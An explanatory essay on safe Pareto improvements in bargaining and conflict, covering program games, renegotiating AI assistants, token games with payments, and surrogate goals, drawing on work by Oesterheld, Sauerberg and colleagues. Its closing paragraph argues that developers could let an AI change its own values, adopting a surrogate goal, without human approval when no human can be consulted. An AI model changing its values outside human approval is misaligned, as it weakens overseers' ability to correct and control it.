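Neither country should disarm unless the other does, since an unarmed country gets −5 against an armed one. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

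The countries could similarly each submit a program that has its commission play the new game if the other program does the same, and makes an armed demand otherwise. A country that submits anything else gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs can support any SPI in this way, provided that the original game already gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

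Agents with definite beliefs about each other may still need a reason to choose such programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when agents that maximise expected utility would do so. In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants pick the same time slot.

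| What the assistants pick | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each person thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists on its own slot. Both then submit programs that always insist, and the two people never meet. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because each was written to ignore what it reads.

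DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. A renegotiating program works out what both original programs would do. If those actions would clash, and the other program also renegotiates and proposes the same alternative, the renegotiating program plays that alternative. Otherwise, it does what its own original program would have done. If both assistants propose slot 3 after a clash, each person gets 1 instead of 0.

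They prove that a player never expects to lose by adding this stage to its program, as long as the player is certain that others won't treat the program worse for being willing to renegotiate. The player gains if the proposals match, and nothing changes otherwise. Players who add the stage whenever they don't expect to lose by it will therefore all add it.

But the players may propose different alternatives after a clash, such as slot 3 and slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list all the alternatives it would accept, and a fixed rule chooses among those on both lists. They prove that, under similar assumptions, each player is willing to list enough alternatives to guarantee everyone at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In this example that is 1 each, the same as either person would get by giving in completely.

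Listing slot 3 is safe for the first person because it gives the other person no more than they would get by conceding. The list has to depend on the other person's program, because otherwise the rule might choose slot 3 when the other person would have accepted slot 1. The guarantee cannot be made stronger in general, since players with certain beliefs do no better even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

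The guarantee is more valuable the worse conflict is compared with giving in, so it is valuable in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, where conflict is worth −100. If two players are dividing 10 units and any division is possible, one efficient outcome gives a player nothing, so the guarantee is 0. The two fixed Successors that each insisted on 6 would already get 0 by failing to agree.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

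An altered delegate works only if the other side can tell what the delegate really wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that rely instead on promises about actions, which others can check by watching what happens. Anyone who breaks a promise can then face punishment in court or damage to their reputation.

In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. By default, each claims the disputed part, either by announcement or with its navy. They agree to play a token game first. Each writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and then both turn their papers over. The result means nothing in itself, but the countries have promised to act on it in a particular way.

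| What the countries choose | Default payoffs | Payoffs through the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The two countries hold a lottery to reach the payoffs of 5 and 2. The winner uses its navy to claim the whole seaway, while the loser only announces a claim to it. This outcome is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The country that wrote "navy" wins with probability two-thirds. Neither country would have claimed the whole seaway by default, because a country that does so alone provokes international outrage.

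Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries have the same reasons to choose each token as they had to choose the corresponding action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld list −5.5 for two navies, but this looks like a slip, since their formula gives −4. The countries can reach −4 by tossing a coin between joint control and war.

The token game therefore still includes some risk of war. The desert commissions could fight harmlessly because their instructions made them dread a harmless clash. In the token game, the countries play for themselves with their real preferences, so if two navies were harmless, both would write "navy" every time. Promises about actions are easier to check than what a delegate wants, but relying on them removes less of the harm.

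Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to use certain options. They find that deciding whether such a promise can produce an SPI is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for large games. If players can prove what they would have done by default, they can agree on a better outcome to replace each bad one. An SPI then exists whenever at least one of the outcomes that remain after bad options are removed can be improved on.

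### Paying for a war instead of fighting it

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add money to token games. Players can promise to destroy some of their own money, pay each other, or pay an outsider.

Their example with an outsider uses a game of Chicken. Each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers promise that if both choose "straight" in the token game, they will both actually swerve and then each pay an outside investor 12. Each then ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, the same as in a crash, but without crashing.

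They sell the right to this payment in advance. If the investor expects each driver to choose "straight" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds. The drivers split this, so each gains 1/3 whatever happens in the token game. The sale must not influence how they play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price secret until the game is over. The scheme also assumes that money can stand in for a crash and that the drivers can pay.

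Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often different methods work by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn independently from between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they recorded whether an SPI existed and how much it could raise the players' total payoff, treating all outcomes that might occur by default as equally likely. Token games with payments clearly outperformed ordinary token games, altered delegates and agreements on a single outcome. Token games in which players burn money also outperformed these methods, but to a lesser extent.

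They also tried a stronger assumption, that delegates ignore any option that is always worse than some random mixture of others. This made SPIs between 11.3% and 53.4% more common, depending on the method. But payments also gave the players more to disagree about when choosing among SPIs, while altered delegates tended to make that choice easier. The results compare the methods on a common basis, but they are a weaker guide to how often real disputes allow an SPI, because real payoffs are not independent random numbers.

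### Whether the threatener will accept the substitute

If Bob followed a rule of ignoring manufactured preferences, he would ignore Alice's aversion and threaten her life. But the rule is meant to protect people from manufactured preferences that would leave them worse off. If Bob can extract as much money by threatening the sphere, and can carry out that threat for less, ignoring her aversion makes him worse off.

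He may instead refuse one substitute to get another. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could also agree that Aliceland would peacefully annex the desert after a harmless clash. Aliceland would prefer this arrangement, while Bobbesia would prefer the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a player can avoid this dispute by accepting whichever safe Pareto improvement (SPI) the other proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. The player may get the arrangement it likes less, but it still avoids war.

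Bob might also doubt that Alice really minds the sphere. In the illustration, suppose he could make one for 10, half the cost of killing her. If q is his confidence that her aversion is real, he expects 18q − 10 from threatening the sphere and 7 from threatening her life, so he switches to the sphere only if q is above about 94%. Even a small doubt can keep him threatening her life, because if she is pretending, she won't pay and he will have made a sphere and gained nothing.

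Baumann argues that Alice is then no worse off than if she had never changed, because she responds to death threats as she did before. But she should convince people of the change before she makes it, since afterwards she will want to keep her horror of spheres secret. An AI might find it easier to convince others, because they could run a faithful simulation of it, or because its designers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

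### Larger demands and when to adopt the goal

People may also take more risks when conflict does less damage, as insured drivers sometimes do. Suppose, in the desert illustration, that each parliament chooses its commission knowing that both sides will probably agree to the SPI. They agree with probability p, and otherwise the commissions play the original game. If both commissions always demand the desert, each country's expected payoff is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3.

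If p is above 75%, a parliament does better with such a commission whatever the other parliament does, so a CDT parliament appoints one. But if both parliaments appoint one, they do better than the original average of 0.75 only if p is above about 94%. If p is between those values, both countries end up worse off than if neither had known about SPIs.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares two ways of playing with the same commissions. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk treats larger demands as a form of moral hazard. It expects agents to accept an SPI only if accepting it doesn't encourage the other side to ask for more. It considers requiring either that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part in the SPI, or that they not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part.

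The second condition could make it important for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand. An AI that already wants to avoid the sphere has something to lose if negotiations fail, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. If it sets its demands first, knowing that it will soon care about spheres instead of lives, it can make reckless demands because its Successor will bear the consequences.

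The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. It plans to test current models for this error, study which early decisions would rule out SPIs later, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. However, it has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. In one example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by allowing surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult a human.
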